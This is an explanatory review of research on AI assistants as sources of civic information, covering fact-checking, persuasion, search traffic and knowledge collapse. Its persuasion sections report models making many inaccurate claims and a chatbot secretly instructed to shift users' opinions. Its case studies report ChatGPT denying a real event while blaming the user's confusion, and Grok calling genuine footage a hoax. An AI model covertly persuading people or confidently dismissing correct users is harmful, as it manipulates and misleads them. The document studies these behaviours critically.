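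Correcting a belief is easier than teaching people to spot new false claims. Jaidka and colleagues tested both using real photographs with false captions, such as a picture of a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio that people had shared as evidence that 200,000 Amish voters had registered for Trump in Pennsylvania. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore got a list of links, a written fact check, a chatbot that asked questions to guide them through the checking, or no help. Among the roughly 2,200 participants analysed, only the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to tell true from false, and only slightly (*d* = 0.10). All three kinds of help made people a little less willing to share the false items.

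A week later, without help, no group did better than the control group. The people who had used the chatbot had fallen behind it, though the difference could just about be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). In India they also seemed to do worse on claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that people trusted the chatbot's verdicts without learning its method. They cite a smaller trial with a similar result, in which people checked news with an AI for a month. Their accuracy rose while they had the AI, but four weeks after they lost it, the 67 who completed the trial were less accurate than when they started.

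Linegar's rumours may have been an easier test of whether a correction carries over to other claims. One explanation of how election offices check their rolls answers several of those rumours, whereas knowing that the Amish picture came from Ohio doesn't help people judge a picture of a Singaporean president.

### Persuading people of anything

Chatbots also change opinions on questions that evidence can't settle. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models. The researchers told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

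A March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points, and an August 2024 version shifted it by 8.6. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Giving the models personal information about each user added less than half a point of persuasion, although many people worry about AI exploiting such information. Techniques that human campaigners use, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most persuasive instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the bare instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

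That persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Those conversations contained about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

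The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A false claim apparently persuades about as well as a true one, presumably because few people can check either during a conversation.

Lin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Their *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature, reports that conversations with AI changed people's preferences between candidates. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) went beyond stated opinions and tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real UK petitions, on causes such as protecting trees. The chatbots did not reveal this aim, and a control group discussed neutral subjects such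 as recycling. As the title says, the chatbots persuaded people to act. Signing a petition takes a moment, which may be why the result differs from the HPV trial, where parents would have had to arrange an injection.

A chatbot that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory does so by producing relevant evidence faster than the person can question it, and the same method can spread false beliefs. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* cites 2026 work, by Costello and colleagues among others, showing that people can also use the models to promote conspiracy beliefs. The conversation's effect on the user depends mainly on what somebody set the assistant to say.

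The clearest evidence for this comes from Aldahoul and colleagues, who measured models' political positions and then ran an experiment on voters. On average, people who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 points towards its position. All of that movement came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side, which shifted opinion by more than 10 points relative to the other conversations. When the models talked naturally, the researchers found no effect, and their data ruled out even the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The leftward lean that auditors find in models' default answers therefore probably changes opinions little in a single conversation. Its effect could still add up over many conversations, or it could steer a voter who asks outright whom to choose.

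A second experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, seems to contradict this. They told GPT-4o either to push one view of an issue or to flatter the user's existing view, and neither instruction changed beliefs more than ordinary GPT-4o did. But they picked the pushed view at random, so some people heard arguments for the true statements and others heard arguments against them, and any opposite effects could have cancelled out in the average.

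### Warnings and accusations of bias

If influence depends on trust, people who lose trust in an assistant should be harder to persuade. The experiment in which a message about bias made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive tested this. Its American participants held at least one belief about economics that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

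Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no message, and by 0.86 among those who saw the strongest one. In the first group 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% in the second. People who saw the strongest message wrote more and argued more, so they were resisting the chatbot rather than ignoring it. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

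Since ChatGPT was giving the expert view, the accusation of partisanship mostly helped people keep mistaken beliefs. A politician who wants supporters to keep a false belief can call an assistant partisan instead of refuting it.

A warning may also protect people from manipulation. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans each talked with a model that was trying to change their mind. The first used GPT-4.1 and covered housing policy, and the second used Grok 4.5 and covered 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short paragraph explaining that developers and others can prompt a model to persuade and that the model may present information selectively.

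The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (plausible range 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would argue worked no better than the general warning. Overall trust in AI hardly changed, which suggests people became warier of being persuaded without rejecting the technology.

Neither trial shows whether people can resist bad arguments and still accept good ones. Orchinik and Rand chose questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and they say the effect on factual beliefs may differ. They also measured opinions right after the conversation, when people had only just read the warning. If Hovland and Weiss were right about the sleeper effect, some of the persuasion the warning seemed to prevent could appear weeks later.

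### What laboratory conversations leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to talk about it. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot service to see what happens when people choose the subject themselves. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, gave them four weeks to get used to the service, and then assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks in August and September 2026. One version was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

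Eight weeks of the secret campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave some people who had used the ordinary version one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the secret campaign would have changed about 1% of votes in the intended direction, and the open conversation about 21%.

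Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Only a third had seen one after five weeks, when the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service. Without those additions, even more people would never have seen one. Velez and colleagues had picked basic income because it fits easily into talk about jobs and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

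The rarity of these arguments can't fully explain the small effect, though. Being in the secretly persuaded group raised the chance of hearing the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard it because of the experiment, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. They were also exposed to less text on basic income, about 54 words per conversation compared with 212. In a side test, users discussed social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to favour it. That moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later, so hidden instructions can evidently work when the conversation is about the relevant subject.

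Repeated persuasion didn't help much either. Weekly surveys showed no build-up in its effect. The users whose habits gave the chatbot the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but changed their minds no more. Some users sensed that something was wrong. They rated the service as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to keep using it, which would be a commercial risk for any company that tried this.

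Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which made persuasion easier than it would normally be. But persuasion was also harder because the chatbot had to be discreet and the researchers changed only its instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. The trial is also a poor guide to what happens when a user raises politics. Someone who asks for help deciding how to vote has chosen the subject and will probably read the whole answer, so the exchange is closer to the open conversation than to a passing remark about basic income. Such users are a small and politically engaged group, and engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

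Outside the laboratory, an assistant also competes with everything else people hear. After Trump won in 2024, Republicans' confidence in the national vote rose by about one point on Linegar's 10-point scale relative to other voters, several times the effect of the prebunking. A participant in a typical persuasion trial hears one side for nine minutes before answering the questions, without hearing objections from a newspaper, relative or election office. None of these experiments had people hear an assistant and an official source contradict each other and then choose whom to believe.

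## What usage and traffic records show

Unlike most of the experiments, chat logs and traffic data record what people do on their own, including whether they visit the sites an answer draws on.

### What people ask in private

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.30 million conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots from 2023 to 2025, taken from three public collections. Two AI models flagged user messages about public power or government. This definition was broad enough to include both a question about a benefit form and an argument about a president.

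About 3.9% of the conversations contained at least one political message. Politics is a minor use, but total use is very large. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so if only 1% were political, that would be 180 million political messages a week.

Most of the political messages were practical. Nearly 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% asked for help with writing and 12% asked the chatbot to summarise, translate or otherwise process a document. Only 9% argued or stated an opinion. Auditors have concentrated on elections, but in the largest collection, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, while government services made up almost 19%.

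The collections are not a random sample of users. People in the largest one had agreed to let researchers publish their chats, so they probably kept some private matters out of them. A smaller collection of chats that users had shared by public link had a much higher political share (18.7%). The AI models also over-counted political messages. In a set of messages checked by hand, about 23% of those the main model had flagged were not political.

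The logs provide less evidence about news and health. Many of the conversations date from 2023, when chatbots often couldn't search the web for the day's news. Zu did not count health questions or distinguish fact-checking from other requests for information.

Political conversations were somewhat more common in countries without political freedom (4.0%) than in free ones (3.1%). People there may be using chatbots because other sources are censored or hard to find, which would fit the survey results from Hong Kong and Turkey. But Zu points out that chatbot users in such countries may also be unusually interested in politics.

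### Asking Grok in public

Requests to Grok on X are public, so researchers can count them and read the answers. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand collected English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity's bot to check a post, made between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026) gives the study's latest count as 1,555,275. An earlier version of *@Grok Is This True?* found that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. Bobek and colleagues found a higher share for Grok, 17.8%, probably because the teams identified requests differently. According to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, "is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

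People were still asking such questions in January and February 2026. Wack and Warren collected a 10% random sample of requests from those months that contained "is this true" or one of three similar phrases. The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies a total of about 479,000, or some 8,000 a day.

In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 38% of exchanges with Grok touched on politics, 9.5% on war and 8.7% on health. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow because 76.8% of users appeared only once. That overstates how shallow adoption is, since someone who asked Grok ten questions could easily appear only once in a random sample of replies.

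Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (57.9% versus 59.3% of the time). The result depends on the posts, though. In an earlier version with 100 posts, the rates were 54.5% and 64.0%, a statistically significant gap.

Neither figure measures accuracy. If professionals disagree about two posts in five, many of the posts must be vague, partly true or hard to check. Someone who asks Grok gets one verdict and doesn't learn that three experts might have given different ones.

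Surprisingly, Wack and Warren found that people doubt true posts about as often as false ones. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false, it rated 51.4% true. Grok's verdicts may be wrong, but where Perplexity could reach a judgement on a sample of them, it agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones.

Fact-checking institutions mostly don't confirm true claims. Wack and Warren cite research in which only 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of those by Snopes, another fact-checking site, rated a claim true or mostly true. X's Community Notes, in which volunteers write and rate corrections, can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate, though volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the doubted posts. Only 3.3% of the doubted posts carried a visible note of any kind, so Grok had given about thirty answers for each post with a visible note. Much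 of what Grok does on X is therefore to reassure users when no institution was doing so.

Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or included a link, while 60% referred to unnamed reports or searches and 10% offered no evidence. Most people who believed Grok's verdicts were treating it as an epistemic authority in the strict sense, because they had no source to check.

Grok may also be displacing the volunteers who write Community Notes. Indicator reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that the numbers of contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch were significantly below what they projected would have happened without Grok. But the projection used only three months of earlier data, so it could easily be wrong. Bobek and colleagues also found that people mostly ask Grok about posts that never get a note. When they ask about the same posts,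 their requests don't predict whether volunteers will correct the post later.

### Clicks from AI answers

The Pew Research Center (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* reports that, across nearly 69,000 searches, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of searches without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of searches that had one.

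Those figures can't show that the summaries caused the difference. Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it may choose questions with short answers, for which people were always less likely to click on a result.

In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted Google's AI summaries before participants saw them and moved the other results up to fill the space. Most participants didn't guess what the study was about.

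Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary links, and those who had it removed clicked 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the summary caused the difference. The groups made about the same number of searches and were equally satisfied with them.

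If searches without a summary also average 0.61 clicks, the loss across all searches is 42% of 38%, or about 16%. The participants were paid panel members using Chrome on desktop computers, so the figure for phones could differ. A third group, which the extension sent to Google's conversational AI Mode, clicked even less, but so many of them dropped out or bypassed the extension that Agarwal and Sen treat the result as exploratory.

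Surveys ask about clicking instead of observing it. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of people in 27 countries said they always or often click through to news sources from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. This looks as if chatbot users hardly ever click. But the percentages are of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of them used chatbots for news at all. According to Tobitt (2026), in *Publishing trends for 2026*, 42% of those users said they always or often click through, and

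0.09 × 0.42 = 0.038

which rounds to 4%. For search to reach 19% with the same habits, 45% of people would have to use it for news. The 4% therefore mostly reflects how few people get news from chatbots.

The 42% figure for clicking on sources is self-reported and probably too high. Only 1% of visits in Pew's records led to a click on a summary's source, although someone who asks a chatbot about the news has more reason to click than someone looking up a cooking time. Chatbot users were more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify the news or learn about its source.

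### Visits to Wikipedia, news sites and government sites

Wikipedia publishes its page views, which makes it easy to study. Google introduced its AI search summaries in the United States in spring 2024, months before it did so in Brazil, India, Indonesia and Japan. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used this delay to compare views of 52,262 English articles with views of the Portuguese, Hindi, Indonesian and Japanese versions of the same articles. They reasoned that if the summaries had no effect, views would have changed by about as much in English as in the other languages.

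The summaries are estimated to have cut traffic to the English articles by about 15%, or 11.5 million visits a day across the sample. The loss was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for science and technology, perhaps because a short answer more often satisfies someone looking up an actor than someone trying to understand a theorem.

The 15% estimate depends heavily on subtracting views rather than percentages. By the paper's averages, daily views of a typical English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216, a drop of 17%. Articles in the other four languages fell from about 153 to 133, a drop of 13% or 14%, though Google had not yet launched the summaries in those countries. Because those articles had so few readers, subtracting their decline takes only about 21 views off the English loss of 242. In percentage terms, the English articles did only about 4% worse than the others. Khosravi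 and Yoganarasimhan chose views because publishers' income depends on them. That is a reasonable way to measure the damage but a less convincing way to work out its cause. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen is better evidence about the cause.

The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the drop to both generative AI and social media (as quoted in FlowingData, 2025). The foundation found the drop after improving its bot detection, because undetected bots had inflated its earlier count.

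News publishers have reported larger losses, mostly from their own data. Ask Studies' *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) reproduces a headline reporting a 56% fall in MailOnline's click-through rate. A publisher in dispute with Google has good reason to publicise its worst figure, and a rate for searches with summaries is a poor guide to a site's total traffic. Google also turns its summaries off for many searches about breaking news and shows links to articles instead, so publishers stand to lose more visits to background explainers than to breaking news stories.

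AI summaries are reducing traffic to news sites, but AI can't be the main reason people visit them less. Tobitt reports that weekly use of news websites and apps fell from 63% of people in 2021 to 51% in 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT existed, and few people use chatbots for news even now. Over the same period, the share who are very interested in news fell from 59% to 46%, and many people moved to social media and video.

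Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for government sites. Summaries probably replace visits most often when the answer is short, as with a voter registration deadline. An election office loses no money when a voter doesn't visit its site, but it misses the chance to tell them about any photo ID requirement.

### Google's case, licences and lawsuits

Google says its AI summaries help websites because they contain links, the people who do click are more interested, and the summaries encourage people to search more. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the summaries had increased the kinds of queries that show them by over 10%. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google usually replies to critics that their studies use the wrong periods and unrepresentative searches.

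Google's case was plausible because publishers had been wrong in a similar dispute. Traffic to Spanish publishers fell when Google News closed in Spain in 2014, which suggests that it had been sending them readers. But Google News mainly listed links, while an AI summary can answer a reader's question by itself.

The experiment contradicts two of Google's claims. People who saw summaries made no more searches than people who didn't. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on a site after clicking or how often they left at once. Links inside the summaries brought in only about 8% of all clicks. Agarwal and Sen's revised estimate of lost clicks is 39.8%. Google can still object that two weeks on desktop computers doesn't cover all its users, and that an experiment on individuals can't measure whether summaries keep people from leaving Google for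 ChatGPT, which would send publishers even fewer visitors.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI summaries, and European competition authorities have received complaints about the summaries. But a publisher that opts out doesn't get its visitors back, because Google can still write the summary from other sites. Opting out would help publishers only if most of them did it together, and that would make the summaries worse.

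Licensing pays publishers for their work even when readers don't visit their sites. Some publishers have signed deals, as the Associated Press did with OpenAI, while others, including the New York Times, have sued AI companies for copying their articles. Agarwal and Sen think licences could replace some advertising income but not the subscribers a newspaper gains from visits to its site. Deals also favour large publishers, since a county newspaper has little to bargain with, and they can make a publisher dependent on the company that took its traffic. Agarwal and Sen suggest this risk of dependence may be why Reddit has hesitated to renew its agreement with Google. Shareholders have sued Reddit, alleging that it played down the effect of Google's AI on its traffic.

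The click data may help decide the lawsuits. In copyright cases, courts consider whether a new use replaces the original in the market, and lost clicks are evidence that it does. Lost clicks don't show whether a particular summary copies protected wording, since a summary could replace an article by repeating only its facts, which anyone is free to do.

### How the supply of facts could shrink

Publishers' deeper worry is a feedback loop in which assistants reduce the income that pays for the reporting the assistants depend on. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen and why it might not.

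Suppose a local news site employs four reporters. Each month, a reporter costs $5,000 and writes 25 stories, and each story attracts 10,000 visits. The site earns $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits. Its 100 stories bring in a million visits and $20,000, which exactly covers the cost of the reporters.

AI answers then cut visits to each story by a fifth, to 8,000. Income falls to $16,000, which pays for three reporters. Their 75 stories bring in 600,000 visits and $12,000, enough for two reporters. Those two bring in $8,000, enough for one, who brings in $4,000, less than a salary. The 20% fall in visits closes the newsroom because each reporter now brings in $1,000 less than they cost.

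As the stories disappear, the assistant's answers get worse. When someone asks why the council closed a swimming pool, the assistant finds no report of the meeting and uses the council's press release or an article about a different pool. Most ordinary errors in the Stanford test of news questions began with a failed search. People who notice the worse answers might return to the news site, but by then it may not have the story either.

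Now suppose the same site still starts with $20,000, but $10,000 comes from subscribers, who keep paying, and the rest comes from advertising at $10 per 1,000 visits. When visits fall by a fifth, income drops to $18,000, enough for three reporters. Their 75 stories bring in $6,000 from advertising, so total income falls to $16,000, which still covers three salaries. The site loses one reporter and then stabilises. Whether a spiral starts depends less on how much traffic a site loses than on how much of its income comes from traffic.

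No study has traced the effect of Google's summaries all the way to reporters' jobs, and the last step, from fewer news stories to worse AI answers, is the least tested. Wikipedia could face a similar problem even though it doesn't rely on advertising. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* quotes the Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

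### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, work out mathematically when a loop of this sort destroys shared knowledge. In their model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the person's own situation, such as their symptoms. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI gives them the personal knowledge directly, so they make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

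The stock also goes out of date as the world changes. If *X* measures how precise shared knowledge is, *c* is what people's learning adds in each period and *d* is how much the world changes, then the stock in the next period, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *c*) + *d*

With the invented values *X* = 5, *c* = 5 and *d* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so *X*′ is 5 and knowledge holds steady. If AI reduces *c* to 3, the right-hand side becomes 1/8 + 0.1 = 0.225 and the stock of knowledge falls to 4.4. If *c* then stays at 3, the stock settles at about 4.2 rather than collapsing.

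In the model, though, *c* doesn't stay at 3. Learning about one's own case is worth less when there is less general knowledge to apply to it, so people cut their effort again. Whether the fall stops depends on how sharply they cut their effort. Acemoglu and colleagues write the cost of effort as *e*^α/α, where α is greater than 1, and a value near 1 means people change their effort a lot when the benefit of effort changes slightly. When knowledge is scarce, halving the stock of general knowledge cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If α is 1.5, people's actual effort falls only to a half, so knowledge recovers. If α is 1.2, below the dividing line of 1.25, effort falls to 18%, which is too little, and the stock shrinks towards zero.

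In the model in MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a society with plenty of knowledge can maintain it as long as AI isn't too accurate. Past a certain accuracy, collective knowledge always collapses in the long run. The paper concludes that governments might impose a temporary moratorium on such AI and then permanently cap its accuracy. Better ways of pooling what people learn, such as public forums, reduce the risk without making the AI's advice worse.

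Kallel and El Louadi (2026) object in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that the result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The best evidence they cite is that questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter relative to similar platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers were evidently asking less in public, but they may have been reasoning just as hard in private chats, or spending the time they saved on harder problems that also add to public knowledge. Robbins criticises the model in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* for assuming identical generations that never overlap, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

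The model fits some kinds of civic information better than others. It assumes that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, which is roughly true for a parent weighing a vaccine, who can't judge advice about their own child without some idea of what the vaccine does. But a voter who learns that their polling place is the primary school and closes at 7.30 p.m. can vote without knowing any election law. The model also treats general knowledge as an unpaid by-product of people's own learning. This describes Wikipedia's editors and X's volunteers quite well, but newspapers pay reporters to produce general knowledge, so licences and subscriptions could sustain a newspaper even if its readers stopped making any effort. Capping the accuracy of answers about voting would cause certain harm now to prevent a speculative harm later.

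### Whether everyone gets the same answer

Because a few assistants answer so many people, they might move public opinion towards expert consensus. The conspiracy dialogues moved people that way, as did the assistants' fact checks in an experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, which improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact checks do. Different assistants also seldom contradict each other. On posts both had rated, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating 52.6% of the time, and one called a post true while the other called it false in only 13.6% of cases.

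Others expect assistants to divide the public, either because people choose different ones or because each assistant adapts to its user. The first has begun to happen on X, where people who ask Grok for fact checks are much more likely to be Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. In the experiment, Republicans and Democrats also reacted differently to the same fact check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

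The evidence that assistants adapt to their users' politics is weaker. In the Princeton study, ChatGPT's memory moved answers only slightly towards the user's party. Assistants also usually have little to adapt to, since only 8.2% of political conversations in Zu's largest collection included the user's own opinion. But this changed among American users after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. They expressed more opinions, in angrier and more extreme terms, while users elsewhere didn't, so assistants may adapt to their users most when the country is most divided.

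At MIT, Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying what assistants tell different voters. They told Hsu that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy, and that they were still working out how to analyse the data rigorously. Personalisation would split the public only if answers differed along political lines, and by more than they vary at random when one person asks the same question twice.

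It also would not always be good for everyone to get the same answer. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds in a mathematical model that replacing several specialised sources with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject. A reader who sees two newspapers disagree at least learns that something is in doubt. But an Arizona voter who checked one assistant's outdated deadline for fixing a mail ballot against another assistant's answer would probably have found the same date.

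## Cases in which assistants, officials and news reports disagreed

Since 2025, assistants have repeatedly contradicted official sources, news reports or both, and in most recorded cases it is now clear who was right.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump confirmed the capture at a press conference that day, according to Jacobson and Ramirez Uribe's *Fact-checking Donald Trump following U.S. attacks on Venezuela* (2026).

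A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine WIRED asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Claude and Gemini answered correctly, but ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," as quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT then blamed the user's "confusion" on sensational headlines and misinformation on social media, according to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity also denied the capture and suggested that the user had come across misinformation.

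WIRED attributed the wrong answers to outdated training data, which ended in September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in the two days between the tests, so ChatGPT probably hadn't searched the first time. Searching costs money and slows the answer, so an automated system decides which questions need it. Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which seems to have led it to use less computing power on the answer.

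Searching doesn't always solve the problem. Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, asked AI assistants whether Trump had captured Maduro. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture, but ChatGPT treated the reports as speculative even though it drew on news articles. It may have done so because developers train assistants to reject false premises. That training helps when someone asks about rigged voting machines, but a model whose knowledge ends in 2024 can treat a question about a real, extraordinary event as a hoax.

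WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior". CJR calls them a product defect, because the companies advertise live search and users can't see the signals that determine whether a search runs. CJR has the better argument, especially about the tone of the answers. If ChatGPT had replied that it had no information after September 2024, it would still have lacked the news, but it wouldn't have told people who had the facts right that someone had fooled them.

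### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Iranian government said the missile had killed more than 100 people. Videos of the aftermath spread on X, and users asked Grok where the videos came from.

Grok repeatedly answered that footage of the strike on the school in Minab was old. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* (2026) reports that Grok identified footage of the strike as a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, found that Grok placed one video first in Pakistan and then in Kabul, where a 2021 bombing had killed dozens of schoolgirls, before accepting on 1 March that it was recent. ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service, Factnameh, traced key footage to the school in Minab, and other news outlets later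 cited its findings.

ASL19 collected similar mistakes about other material from the war.

| What the post showed | Grok's answer | What it really was |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of fresh graves | Jakarta, and elsewhere a different explanation | Graves of the Minab victims |
| Missiles raining on Israeli cities | In English, real, with a date; in Arabic, linked to Gaza | AI-generated |
| Iranian strikes destroying parts of Israel | Recent footage from Tehran | An earlier Israeli strike in Gaza |
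| People pledging allegiance to Mojtaba Khamenei, the Supreme Leader's son | Sometimes fabricated, sometimes real | AI-generated |

Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows, partly from the wording of the question, rather than examining the image as an investigator would. Asking in another language can therefore change the guess. Mahadevan advises people to ask narrow questions, such as what text is visible or which parts are too blurry to identify, instead of "Is this real?", which is close to the question people ask Grok most.

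Some doubt about the Minab material was reasonable, because fake images of the real strike were also circulating. Atkinson (2026), in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, showed that a picture of wrapped bodies was one of them. Iran's government was right that the strike had happened, but EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the Iranian embassy in Austria published a fake image of it, a blood-spattered schoolbag made with Google's AI.

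Grok handled this uncertainty badly. In its Kabul answer, it noted that the news came only from Iranian state media and that independent verification was impossible, but still called the clip a recycled hoax. A lack of confirmation on the first day is weak evidence against a report from a provincial town in a country under attack. Suppose that only one real strike in ten is independently confirmed within a day and that invented strikes never are. Someone who thought the report 50% likely to be true should then lower that only to about 47% when no confirmation comes. According to a fact-check quoted by the EBU, Grok stuck to its mistake for hours and called media reports a hoax, while accepting posts from disinformation accounts that gave no evidence.

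Responsibility for the strike took longer to establish and is still not fully settled. *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026) reported on 2 March that Iranian ministries blamed the United States and Israel, that neither country had commented, and that it wasn't clear who had fired the missile. A viral claim that Iran had confessed was false. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. An assistant asked about the strike today should attribute that explanation to those officials and add that the Pentagon has published no conclusion.

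### Why errors dominate the record

ASL19's review in March listed Grok's mistakes. Six months later, ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted the replies in which Grok mentioned Factnameh. There were three on the day before the war, 147 on its first day, and 560 in total by the ceasefire on 8 April, in 17 languages. Many of these replies correctly identified the Minab footage or exposed AI-generated pictures. The two reviews give very different impressions of how Grok performed in the same weeks.

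Neither review gives an error rate. The March review doesn't count the questions that Grok answered correctly, and the later one counts mentions, not all of which are accurate answers. ASL19 also has an interest in assistants citing its service. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined a larger set of about 130,000 posts and also found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. Those posts came from the first days of the earlier war, in June 2025, when fact-checking was hardest.

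Reporters cover assistants' errors more often than their correct answers, so errors look more common than they are in any collection of cases. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 questions about a war and gets 97% of them right. If reporters write about one in 20 of its 300 wrong answers and one in 2,000 of its 9,700 right ones, they produce 15 stories about errors and roughly five about correct answers. Three-quarters of the coverage is then about errors.

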